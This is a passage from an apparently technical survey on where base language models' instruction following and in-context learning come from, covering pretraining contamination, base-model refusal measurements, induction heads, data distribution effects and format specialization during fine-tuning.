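A short prompt or a small training set can bring out instruction following only if the model has already learned most of what it needs in pretraining. The argument for a latent ability usually assumes that the model learned this from ordinary text, but the pretraining data may also have contained billions of tokens of instructions with good answers. In that case, fine-tuning would only continue what pretraining had begun. Hewitt and colleagues say that whether the data contained such text is a critical question for interpreting their results.

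### Where such text comes from

People wrote requests and answers long before chatbots existed. On a cooking forum, for example, one person asks for a tiramisu recipe and another posts it. An and colleagues suggest that models learn how responses relate to instructions by training on such text, such as the question threads on Stack Exchange, a common source of pretraining data. If so, these threads would explain how models acquire the latent ability through plain text prediction, before any fine-tuning.

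Chatbot output on the web is more of a problem. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and people have posted its answers online ever since. A base model trained on those pages still learns by predicting web text, but an instruction-tuned model wrote some of that text, so the base model may learn an assistant's habits from it before any fine-tuning.

Developers also add instruction data on purpose, usually late in pretraining, which is effectively instruction tuning. If a base model trained this way follows instructions, that is not evidence that plain text alone would have been enough to teach it to do so.

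### What is known about the models

Few developers publish their pretraining data, so the record is uneven:

| Base model | Instruction data added on purpose | Web text from after ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 1 | None reported | None |
| Llama 2 | Not disclosed | None, if the reported cutoff is right |
| OLMo-7B-Feb2024 | None intentionally | About ten weeks' worth at most |
| Gemma 2 | Not disclosed | Possible |
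| Qwen 1.5 | Apparently yes | Possible |
| Qwen2 | Yes | Possible |

Meta released Llama 2 publicly but described its data only vaguely, as Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dolma*. Hewitt and colleagues therefore could not be sure that Meta had left out instruction data. However, Llama 2's pretraining text reportedly ends in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared.

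The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published Dolma, the corpus it used to train OLMo-7B-Feb2024, and said it had not intentionally included instruction data. But about 2.5 trillion of Dolma's 3.1 trillion tokens come from 25 web snapshots made by Common Crawl, an organization that archives web pages. The last snapshot is labeled 2023-06, for the sixth week of 2023. ChatGPT was released at the end of November 2022, so only the last one or two snapshots could contain its answers.

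Even the last snapshot alone could contain a fair amount of chatbot text. If the snapshots were equally large, it would contribute about 100 billion tokens. If one in 100,000 of those came from a copied chatbot answer, the total would be a million tokens, more than the 750,000 in LIMA. Scattered through three trillion tokens, that text should have much less effect than it would in fine-tuning, but nobody can rule out some effect.

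Response tuning nevertheless worked about equally well on Llama 2 and OLMo, with win rates of about 43%. Explaining both results by contamination would probably require assuming that Llama 2 was trained on undisclosed instruction data and OLMo on stray chatbot text. Ordinary questions and answers on the web could explain both.

The assurance about OLMo covers only the February 2024 model. For the next version, described in *OLMo 1.7–7B*, Ai2 changed the corpus to draw on more diverse sources.

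Qwen's developers say they mixed "high-quality multi-task instruction data" into Qwen2's pretraining to improve instruction following, as they had with earlier Qwen models. They also used Qwen models to write some of the pretraining text. The earlier finding that later Qwen base models succeed on bare questions is therefore weak evidence about what models learn from plain text.

*A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) now lists instruction data among the usual ingredients of mid-training. It reports that making this data about 1% of the training samples greatly reduces the amount of instruction tuning needed afterward. A released "base" model may already have been through mid-training. Ai2's Olmo 3 base model, for example, has been through pretraining, mid-training and a stage for long texts. Ai2 publishes the data for each stage, so researchers can at least check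 what the model was trained on.

### Refusals by base models

Refusals are useful for detecting chatbot influence because chatbots refuse in a recognizable style. In 2024, researchers gave 100 harmful requests to the base models Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. They decoded greedily and counted a response as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" or "As an AI".

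On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests, and their chat versions refused 90%. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning does not teach refusal from scratch.

Many of the refusals by Qwen and Gemma closely resembled a chat model's, so the two models may have learned them from chat model output in their pretraining data. Qwen also handled its chat template without fine-tuning. Gemma mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense in its own template until the researchers changed the wording slightly.

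LLaMA 1 is the more informative case because all its web text dates from before November 2022. It still refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were often short and blunt, while Vicuna, a chat model made from LLaMA 1, gave long moral explanations. Sometimes LLaMA 1 claimed that it didn't understand the request or couldn't help, which the researchers called an "incompetent refusal".

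The counting method can't separate real refusals from statements of ignorance, so it counts "I'm sorry, I don't know how to do that" as a refusal. One of the researchers later suggested that such sentences are very common on the internet. A forum user who asks how to do something illegal may well get one in reply.

Readers disputed whether these were base models. One suspected that the developers had done some safety training before release and proposed a test on Pythia, whose training data are public. The researchers tried Pythia 12B, which was trained on the Pile, a text collection from 2020. It refused 13% of harmful requests when a plain template labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant", and all of them when the prompt began by describing a polite and helpful AI assistant, though many of these refusals were incompetent too.

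The introduction didn't mention refusing, so a base model can apparently infer from a character's description how the character would respond, and text from 2020 was enough for this. As another reader remarked, a model would probably predict that a "henchman" has fewer scruples than an assistant. However, Pythia often wrote nonsense with the plain template, so its perfect score with the longer one may be partly due to a stock phrase that suits any request.

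Other readers pointed to Qwen's added instruction data and to Gemma 2, whose developers had filtered its pretraining text to reduce "unwanted or unsafe utterances". If a filter removes passages in which someone complies with a harmful request, refusals make up a larger share of the remaining text. The reader who proposed this explanation partly withdrew it after finding that it didn't fit LLaMA 1, but still thought that filtering and chatbot text could largely explain why newer models refuse more fluently.

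Part of the disagreement was about what "base model" means. One participant argued that a model with instruction data in its pretraining mix is still trained to predict the next word, and that it hardly matters whether those examples come early or late. Another replied that such a model has not been trained only to predict text from the internet. Both points are correct, but the claim that instruction following is latent depends on what the training data contains. If the training text consisted entirely of instructions and answers, next-word prediction would be a form of instruction tuning.

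Together, LLaMA 1 and Pythia show that chatbot text isn't necessary for a base model to refuse. Such text may well be why newer models' refusals are more polished, but the comparison can't establish that, because LLaMA 1 also differs from the newer models in general ability and how its developers trained it.

### Adding 7% instruction data

Comparisons between released models always have this weakness. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Bilibili, a Chinese video platform, avoided it in *Index SLM Technical Report* by changing only the data. They used a small language model with 1.9 billion parameters, excluding embeddings.

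Two runs continued pretraining from the same main-stage checkpoint, each for 50,000 steps with a falling learning rate. One used natural text with a larger share of books, papers and encyclopedias. The other used the same mixture plus 7% instruction data.

| Benchmark | Natural text | With 7% instruction data |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 43.75 | 51.21 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 42.75 | 59.57 |
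| GSM8K (mathematics problems) | 12.81 | 28.89 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 12.20 | 18.29 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 63.21 | 57.80 |

Instruction data added about 7 points on MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, and more than doubled the score in mathematics. It made up 7% of the training tokens. At the released model's batch size of 4 million tokens, 50,000 steps would cover 200 billion tokens, including 14 billion tokens of instruction data, nearly 19,000 times as much as LIMA contains.

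The only score in the table that fell was for HellaSwag, the test closest to ordinary text prediction. Li and colleagues also released two full models, and the one trained with instruction data scored far higher on HellaSwag than the one trained without it, at 80.69 against 62.63. The fall may therefore be peculiar to the shorter runs, rather than a sign that the model had become better at answering and worse at continuing text.

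None of these benchmarks includes requests to write something like a recipe or a letter. The MMLU evaluation gives the model five worked examples and compares the probabilities of the possible answers, so a model can do well without answering a bare request. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much instruction data improves instruction following, but it does show that two base models of the same size and design can score very differently because of a few percent of their data. One base model may seem to have more latent ability than another because its developers added more instructions to its pretraining data.

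The effect may also stay hidden until later training. In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) mid-trained Llama-3.2-3B on another 20 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and worked solutions, with or without 1% instruction data. They then trained both versions by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. When the mix included short worked solutions, the version that had seen instructions began to outperform the other after about 200 steps, and its responses grew in length more smoothly. A small amount of instruction data can thus improve later training, and an observer might mistake the result for an ability that came from plain text.

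### Pretraining on nothing but instructions and answers

Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026), in *FineInstructions*, went further and replaced the whole pretraining corpus. They turned web documents into instructions with answers and trained models on these pairs from scratch.

The researchers started with about 18 million real queries, largely from search engines, forums and chatbot logs, and had a language model turn each into a template with gaps. For instance, a request to compare two named phones would become a request to compare any two products. For each document, a search program found templates that the document could answer. Another model filled the gaps and extracted an answer, with at least 80% of its text copied from the document. A third model graded the pairs, and the researchers kept only those that scored 4 or 5 out of 5.

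They then trained models of 1.8 billion parameters on the original documents or on the new pairs, using the same number of tokens for each. At test time, they gave the models trained on ordinary documents a simple template with the headings "Instruction" and "Answer". MixEval consists mostly of knowledge questions, and MT-Bench-101 of open-ended requests graded out of 10. The last column gives the share of AlpacaEval comparisons that each model won against the FineInstructions model trained on the same source corpus.

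| Pretraining data | MixEval | MT-Bench-101 | Wins against FineInstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original documents, 23 billion tokens | 17.8% | 1.9 | 26.4% |
| FineInstructions, 23 billion tokens | 31.7% | 2.8 | – |
| Original documents, 300 billion tokens | 24.0% | 3.5 | 36.4% |
| Question-and-answer data, 300 billion tokens | 27.1% | 3.4 | 23.9% |
| FineInstructions, 300 billion tokens | 33.0% | 3.9 | – |

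Training on instructions gave better results throughout, but the model trained on 300 billion tokens of ordinary documents won more than a third of its comparisons with a model trained only on instructions and answers. Patel and colleagues also read responses and found that all the models answered reasonably well, with few degenerate outputs. Training on ordinary documents was therefore enough for a model to answer questions roughly when the prompt included two headings.

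The opponent was weak, however, scoring 3.9 out of 10 on open-ended requests, so winning a third of the comparisons was much easier than it would have been against a good assistant. The "ordinary" documents were web pages, which contain forum threads and may contain chatbot text. The experiment shows what a model learns from a typical web corpus, including any instruction-like text it contains.

The row for question-and-answer data shows that such text isn't always useful. An earlier project generated these questions automatically and placed them after the document they referred to. Many, such as "What club does Helen like?", make no sense without that document. A model trained on this data did better on knowledge questions than one trained on the original documents, but slightly worse on open-ended requests, and it lost more often to FineInstructions. Patel and colleagues think the variety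 of their instructions explains the difference. If they are right, the amount of question-and-answer text in a corpus doesn't reliably predict how well a model will follow requests.

### Checking for contamination

An and colleagues considered a narrower form of contamination. They had trained four base models on responses alone, and the models' pretraining data, which are not public, might have included text in the chat template they used.

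They give two reasons to doubt this. One is that the untuned models almost never produced an acceptable answer in that template, which they should have been able to do if they had been trained on much text of this kind. This is evidence that the pretraining data contained little text in that template, but not that it contained few instructions overall. A model could have been pretrained on millions of instructions in another format and still fail in this one. Training on responses would then teach it to apply what it had already learned to the new format.

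The other reason is that response tuning also worked on OLMo-7B, whose pretraining data is public. After training on responses alone, OLMo won 37% of comparisons with its instruction-tuned version, close to the 39% to 41% for Llama-3.1-8B. When the training responses included refusals, OLMo refused 68% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, compared with 97% after training on full instruction-response pairs. Undisclosed data in the other models therefore can't be the main reason that response tuning works.

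An and colleagues write that OLMo's developers confirmed that the pretraining data contained no instruction data. Hewitt and colleagues report a weaker statement, that the developers did not intentionally include any. Some chatbot text could therefore have been included unintentionally.

### Models trained on old books

Text from before the age of computers contains neither. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter base model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on text from 1700 to 1913, nearly 98% of it from one collection of digitized library books.

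Such a corpus still contains requests and answers. Levine and colleagues drew training pairs for talkie from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and letter-writing guides, and Luo and colleagues took dialogues from catechisms and parliamentary debates. The corpus has an advantage here because people wrote all of its instruction-like text for one another.

The date limits are not perfect. Talkie can produce facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the founding of the United Nations, probably because modern introductions or wrongly dated documents got through the filter. These leaks are unlikely to include many conversations with chatbots.

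So far, these models provide only hints about latent instruction following. After fine-tuning on the pairs from old reference works, talkie was trained further on a wider range of requests, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. Its average rating for instruction following rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5 during this further training. The low starting score might mean that models learn the link between requests and answers poorly from old books. It might also reflect bad scans, since models learn much less efficiently from conventional machine transcriptions than from human ones. The later gain came with modern feedback, so it isn't evidence of what talkie had learned from the old text.

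Luo and colleagues kept their fine-tuning data closer to the period. They fine-tuned TypewriterLM on 1,000 examples whose responses use only words from a source passage written before 1914, plus a short list of function words. Claude Opus wrote the instructions, and people checked them. The researchers also trained the base model on the same examples in reverse, so that it wrote an instruction to fit a given response. After a language-model judge discarded the incoherent pairs, 287,860 remained. A model trained on old books could evidently learn to match requests with answers from 1,000 examples, though the total after filtering doesn't show how often it succeeded.

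Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" of talkie, with the same architecture and amount of computation but trained on web pages. For a direct test, researchers could train both base models on the same old texts with the instructions removed, then compare how often they answer requests that a reader in 1930 would have understood. If talkie improved about as much as its twin, neither chatbot text nor added instruction data could be necessary for instruction following. If only the twin improved, the modern web would be the more likely source, though researchers would first have to rule out the poor quality of the old transcriptions as the cause.

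## How in-context learning arises during pretraining

Base models can also learn tasks that probably don't appear in their pretraining data. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 words with a random symbol inserted between the letters, such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", and asked for the original word. With 100 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 restored about two thirds of the words.

On other tasks, the examples mostly seemed to show what kind of answer the experimenter wanted. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, but the text given to the model doesn't indicate that the next word is the last. GPT-3 scored 76.2% without examples. With the passages presented as fill-in-the-blank exercises, it scored 72.5% with one example and 86.4% with several. One example was apparently too few to show that the blank stood for exactly one word.

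A model may learn a new task from the examples in its prompt, or it may use them to recognize a task it already knows. Brown and colleagues left open which happens. GPT-3's developers trained it only to predict the next token, so something about that training must have made it able to use examples.

### Induction heads

Most current language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of positions, one per token. Their layers contain attention heads, which let each position collect information from earlier ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how two heads in different layers can work together to continue a repeated pattern. If B followed A earlier in the text, the heads make B more likely after the next A.

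Take the text "Mrs Dursley met Mrs", and suppose that each word is one token. A head in an early layer, called a previous-token head, gives each position a record of the token before it:

| Position | Token | Record added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mrs | none |
| 2 | Dursley | comes after "Mrs" |
| 3 | met | comes after "Dursley" |
| 4 | Mrs | comes after "met" |

The induction head is in a later layer. At position 4, where the current token is "Mrs", it attends to position 2, whose record matches that token, and raises the probability of the token there, "Dursley". The same procedure works for any pair of tokens, even in a random sequence, and researchers use such sequences to identify these heads.

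Copying usually improves predictions because real text repeats itself, but it can also cause errors. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions for the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after its induction heads formed. The model became better at completing the repeated name "Dursleys" but worse at the first "Mrs Potter", where it now predicted "Dursley".

Some induction heads also match tokens by meaning. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head helped translate between English, French and German. Another worked on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a color and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. When the model had to supply the number, the head directed about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the same type. This is close to learning from demonstrations, although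 Olsson and colleagues picked these heads as illustrations.

### How strong the evidence is

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers during training. They measured in-context learning as the difference in prediction loss between the 50th token of a text and the 500th, where the loss is lower. The difference was below 0.15 early in training, rose to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. Induction heads formed during the same period.

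That could be a coincidence, so the researchers also changed the architecture. An ordinary one-layer transformer can't form induction heads, because an induction head needs the output of a head in an earlier layer. These one-layer models showed no such jump. When the researchers let each head mix in information about the previous token directly, the jump appeared in one-layer models and came earlier in deeper ones.

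The most direct test was to switch heads off in trained models. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The researchers did not run this test on their large models, and they rated their own evidence accordingly:

| Role of induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with other layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
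| Most in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" discusses another possible explanation for large models. Around the time of the jump in in-context learning, a model may learn to combine heads across layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms together.

### Heads that represent the task

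Later work supports the idea that other mechanisms matter. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task the examples demonstrate. To find the function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over prompts with correct examples, such as countries paired with their capitals. They then inserted this average while the model read a prompt with shuffled answers. If the right answer became more probable, the head carried information about the task.

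Yin and Steinhardt tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy on tasks with ten examples in the prompt. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads that did not also rank high as function-vector heads hurt accuracy about as little as removing random heads.

The two studies disagree largely because they measured different things. When Yin and Steinhardt used the loss difference between the 50th and 500th tokens, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models. A model can get much better at predicting long texts by reusing names and phrases, without getting much better at learning a task from examples.

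In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 (about 2 billion tokens), and function-vector heads appeared later, around step 16,000 (about 34 billion tokens). Many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, but no heads changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning to copy may help models develop the more abstract function-vector mechanism.

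Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested whether a model must learn to copy before it can learn in context. They trained two models with a billion parameters on the same 41.7 billion tokens. For one of them, whenever a pair of neighboring tokens had already occurred earlier in the text, they left the second token out of the loss because the model could have predicted it by copying. This removed 31.7% of the tokens from the loss, so training rewarded copying much less.

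The model ended up 66% less accurate than the ordinary model at repeating random sequences, and only one of its 128 heads ever matched patterns strongly, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. A control model that ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens copied normally when tested early in training.

The model with weak copying could still learn from examples. It averaged 19.5% on 34 tasks that required it to generate the answer, such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing other countries paired with their capitals. The ordinary model averaged 20.6%. When the researchers excluded examples that shared the correct answer, the model with weak copying did better than the ordinary one, with 22.1% against 15.1%. The ability also appeared at about the same point in training in both models. This kind of learning therefore doesn't seem to require the sudden rise of induction heads, although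 the weaker copying that remained could have helped. The main comparison uses one training run for each model, but two further pairs of runs and a pair of larger models with 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

### Bursts and rare items

These studies describe what forms inside a model but don't explain why training on ordinary text produces it. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) notes that it is unclear when and why induction heads form in models trained on language. Text length may be one factor. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues found that in a minimal artificial task, the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the input length, so doubling the length makes the time about four times as long.

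Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, looked for the cause of in-context learning in the training data. They used images of handwritten characters, which let them control exactly how often each item appeared. Each training sequence had eight images with number labels, followed by an image for the model to label. A character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could memorize the labels.

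In some sequences, which Chan and colleagues call bursty, the character to be labeled had already appeared three times, so the model could copy its label from the context without having memorized it. To test whether the model had learned to do this, the researchers showed it two new characters and randomly labeled them 0 and 1, so that only a model that used the context could do better than chance.

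In-context learning emerged only when the data had both bursts and many rare characters. It grew stronger as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600 and then to 12,800, which made each one rarer and harder to memorize. Giving characters several possible labels also strengthened it, as did using drawings of the same character by different people.

Ordinary text has similar properties. The word "mascarpone" is rare on the web, but a page about tiramisu may use it ten times. A model predicts such a page better if it uses the earlier text on the page as well as what it learned in training.

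Most of the models either used the context or memorized labels, but seldom did both. Language models clearly do both, and the uneven frequency of words may be the reason. Chan and colleagues made the frequency of the character at rank x proportional to

1 / x^α

With α = 0, all characters were equally common, and the model relied on context. With α = 1, the tenth most common character appeared a tenth as often as the most common one, and the model both memorized the common characters and learned new ones from context. Word frequencies in natural languages also follow this formula, with α close to 1. In-context learning declined when the frequencies were much more uneven.

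Recurrent networks of the same size, an older design without attention, never beat chance on the new characters, so the data alone were not enough to produce in-context learning. The experiments used small transformers and sequences of labeled images. They identify conditions that could explain in-context learning in language models, but they don't show how much each condition matters there.

### In-context learning can fade

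In-context learning can also disappear with further training. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) repeated the character experiment but trained for up to 50 million steps, a hundred times as long. The models first learned to use the context and then gradually stopped, even though their training loss kept falling and every training sequence still contained the answer.

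The decline also occurred in deeper models. More characters or moderately uneven frequencies slowed or delayed it, and penalizing large parameter values seemed to prevent it. The researchers saw the same decline when they replaced the images with LLaMA models' internal representations of words, though the task was still to match items with labels.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, traced the decline of in-context learning in a two-layer transformer. By the end of training, the model looked among the labels in the context for the one it had memorized for the character it was labeling. The researchers had expected it to rely on memory alone. When they swapped two familiar characters' labels in the context, the model followed the swap early in training but gave the memorized labels late in training.

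The two strategies shared machinery. Second-layer heads kept copying a label from the context, while first-layer heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position. In the experiments, in-context learning could not emerge quickly unless the slower strategy developed alongside it, which explains why in-context learning appeared at all. In-context learning no longer faded when the context contained the exact image to be labeled instead of another drawing of the same character.

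The language models discussed here show little sign of such fading. Yin and Steinhardt found that the Pythia models' accuracy when given examples kept rising throughout training. One likely reason is that a language model is trained on most of its text only once or a few times, and new text keeps introducing names and facts it could not have memorized.

### Examples with random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Min, Lyu and colleagues replaced the labels in demonstrations with random ones and found that accuracy on classification and multiple-choice tasks barely fell. The result held across 12 models, including GPT-3. If models learned these tasks from the examples, wrong labels should have lowered accuracy much more.

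Examples in a prompt can be informative even when their labels are random. Suppose a prompt shows film reviews, each marked "positive" or "negative" at random. The examples still show that the inputs are reviews, that the answer is one of two words, and where the answer belongs. The model can already classify reviews as positive or negative, so this may be enough. In such cases, the examples help the model identify a task it can already do more than they teach it a new one.

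The experiment by Şahin and colleagues shows how much the listed labels can matter. On three tasks that required judging whole sentences, the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 39.2% to 4.7% when no example had the correct answer. If a task has only two labels, every example then has the wrong one, and a model that follows its context will give that label.

The finding does not extend to every task or model. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023) reports that when all the labels are reversed, large models can follow the reversal, while small ones tend to keep to the labels' usual meanings. Large models can therefore use the pairing of inputs and labels even when it contradicts what they learned in pretraining.

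Pairing inputs with their correct answers also matters when the answers are not a short list of labels. Yin and Steinhardt treated prompts with shuffled answers as uninformative. In most of their models, adding the output of the function-vector heads restored most of the accuracy lost with such prompts. The models could evidently perform the tasks, and the heads supplied the information that correct examples would have provided. Pairing matters for open-ended requests too, since mismatched questions and answers in a prompt like URIAL lowered base models' scores.

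Chan and colleagues tested transformers on new characters with randomly assigned labels, so the models could learn the labels only from the context. The researchers cite this as evidence against the view that models merely draw on examples from training. The result shows that a transformer can learn new associations from its context, but not how often a language model does so when it could use a task it already knows.

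### The order in which skills appear

Recognizing a task is useful only if the model can already perform it. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed ten models from the OLMo, LLM360 and Pythia projects, ranging from 410 million to 13 billion parameters, through up to a trillion tokens of pretraining. They tested the models on 53 simple tasks and 38 that combined simple ones, and recorded when accuracy first passed a fixed threshold, usually 80%.

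Every model learned copying and simple pronoun questions early. Changing letter case came next, followed by forming plurals and "-ing" forms, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge. Multi-step arithmetic and most combined tasks came last, if at all.

The order was similar even between models trained on different data. Liu and colleagues measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Across all 45 pairs of models, the correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93.

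The agreement depends on how one defines when a skill appears. The average correlation fell to about 0.5 when the researchers used a given share of each model's own best score as the threshold, rather than a fixed 80%. The relative threshold can count a weak model as having a skill early because its best score is low. The fixed threshold avoids this but ignores partial ability below it.

Combined tasks usually appeared no earlier than their parts. For example, turning "run" into "RUNNING" requires producing the "-ing" form and putting it in capitals. This order held in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 others, the combined task appeared before one of its parts, and in 3 it appeared before both. Those three all involved finding a first letter, and the test design may explain them, because the simple version used a whole sentence while the combined versions used a single word.

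The models' internal representations of the tasks contained similar information. Using only these representations, Liu and colleagues could predict how accuracy on a combined task would develop during pretraining, explaining 68% to 84% of the variation on average, depending on the model. This suggests that the later skills build on processes that the earlier ones also use.

### From examples to bare instructions

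Most of these experiments tested models with examples in the prompt, so they don't show when a base model learns to obey an instruction alone. The word puzzles that Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 show how far apart the two abilities can be:

| Task | Instruction only | One example | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove inserted symbols | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Restore a word whose letters have been rotated | 3.7% | 21.7% | 37.9% |
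| Solve an anagram with two letters fixed at each end | 8.9% | 25.9% | 39.7% |
| Solve an anagram with one letter fixed at each end | 2.3% | 8.6% | 15.1% |
| Reverse a word | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

GPT-3 could do the first four tasks far better than it did with the instruction alone. It may have failed to connect the description with the operation, or to infer what form the answer should take. The examples could have fixed either problem or taught it the operation. Examples did not help with reversing words, which GPT-3 could not do.

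The gap was much smaller on the trivia questions described earlier, where many examples raised GPT-3's score by only about seven points. Questions followed by answers are common on the web, unlike instructions to remove symbols from words. Learning to follow instructions may therefore depend on having seen similar requests fulfilled, even in a model that already learns well from examples.

Induction heads can't explain how a model answers a request that comes without examples. When the whole prompt is "Give me a recipe for tiramisu", it contains no earlier recipe to copy. Copying could even make an answer less likely. After GPT-3 responded to the request about the moon landing with another request, the repeated pattern would have made a third request more likely. The results on bursts, rare items, fading and random labels concern only what models do with examples.

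Function-vector heads are a more plausible link between in-context learning and instruction following. If an instruction could activate the same internal representation of a task as a set of examples does, a model would only need to learn which words refer to which task. Yin and Steinhardt did not test this, since all their prompts contained examples.

The tasks Liu and colleagues used are closer to instructions, since some include a question or a direction in words. But the tasks have short, fixed answers, and the researchers designed them to be solved through in-context learning, so the order they found is weak evidence about when a model would write a recipe on request. Researchers could test this directly by applying response tuning to a series of checkpoints from one pretraining run. If an early checkpoint learned from examples but still ignored requests after this tuning, that would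 show that in-context learning develops first.

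## A language model trained to answer only True or False

A model that can pick up a task from an example in its prompt may stop doing so after a little training on a single task. Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Two-Stage LLM Fine-Tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* with mT5 XXL, a multilingual base model with 13 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on RTE, a set of 2,490 pairs of statements, to write "True" if the second statement in a pair follows from the first and "False" if it doesn't.

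The model kept its ordinary output layer, so it could still write any word. The researchers then gave it other tasks, each with one worked example in the prompt. After 300 training steps, it answered 90% of trivia questions with "True" or "False". After 500 steps, it did the same for more than 99% of requests to translate English into German. With 64 pairs per step, 300 steps are fewer than eight passes through the training data.

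One prompt asked for a one-sentence summary of a report on Lewis Hamilton's victory in the Italian Grand Prix. Before fine-tuning, mT5 gave a summary but named the wrong race, writing that Hamilton had won the British Grand Prix. After fine-tuning, it wrote "True".

Wang and colleagues call this format specialization, where "format" means whatever the training outputs have in common, such as language, length, style or capitalization. Every answer in RTE is one of two words, so training rewards the model for writing one of them after any input. The chess-trained models, which answered almost every request with a game, may be another case, though the poem-trained models mostly did not show it.

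Whether a task's score fell depended mainly on the form of its answers, which supports this explanation. Two of the eight test tasks also call for answers such as "True" and "False", and the model did no worse on them than before. Its scores on the other six fell to almost zero. When the researchers instead fine-tuned mT5 on OpenbookQA, a multiple-choice test with the answers A to D, it scored zero on the two true-or-false tasks as well.

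### Format before content

A model can reduce its training loss a lot just by learning the format. Suppose mT5 at first gives "True" and "False" a probability of 0.1% each. Its loss on the correct word is −log 0.001, or about 6.9. If it learns to write one of the two words but can't tell which is correct, it gives each 50% and the loss falls to about 0.7. Learning to judge the statements can then reduce the loss by at most 0.7.

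Wang and colleagues tested whether the format really comes first by shuffling the labels in RTE, so that they no longer had anything to do with the statements. From the shuffled data, a model can learn to write "True" or "False" but not when to write which. The researchers then compared the gradients for the real and the shuffled labels on the same inputs. A gradient gives the direction in which a change to the weights affects the loss most. The measure was the cosine similarity,

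cos(g, g_format) = (g · g_format) / (|g| × |g_format|)

where g is the gradient for the real labels and g_format the gradient for the shuffled ones. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

At the start of training, the similarity was close to 1 in the parts of the network the researchers examined, so the model's first step was almost the same as it would have been on shuffled labels. After 400 steps, the similarity had dropped to about 0.2, and nearly all the model's answers to other tasks were "True" or "False". The later figure is harder to interpret because once a model writes only those two words, training on shuffled labels can teach it little more about format and may mostly undo what it has learned about the statements.

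### A soft prompt that learns the format

If a model learns the format first, a removable part could learn it in place of the weights. Wang and colleagues built a two-stage method on this idea:

1. They freeze the model and put 100 trainable vectors, called a soft prompt, in front of every input. The vectors take the place of words but need not correspond to any. Training adjusts only these vectors.
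2. They freeze the soft prompt, leave it in place and train the model's weights on the same task.

In the second stage, the soft prompt already makes the model write "True" or "False", so the format adds little to the loss. Training can therefore change the weights mainly to help the model classify the statements more accurately. For tasks with another format, the researchers remove the soft prompt.

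The table shows results after training on RTE. Prompts for the eight other tasks included one example. The scores are accuracy for the first three rows, exact match for trivia and web questions, and overlap with reference texts for the rest, all out of 100.

| Task | Before fine-tuning | Standard fine-tuning | Two-stage method |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE, the training task | 47.7 | 92.1 | 92.8 |
| CB (does one statement follow from another?) | 46.4 | 73.2 | 66.1 |
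| WiC (does a word have the same meaning twice?) | 49.7 | 50.0 | 51.4 |
| Trivia questions | 17.6 | 0.15 | 17.6 |
| Questions from web searches | 9.7 | 0.05 | 11.1 |
| English to German | 4.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| English to Romanian | 1.8 | 0 | about 0.7 |
| News summaries | 6.4 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Summaries of how-to articles | 4.6 | 0 | 4.8 |

The two-stage method taught the model RTE as well as standard fine-tuning did, and the model kept its ability to answer questions and write summaries. Its translation scores, which were already very low, fell by about half.

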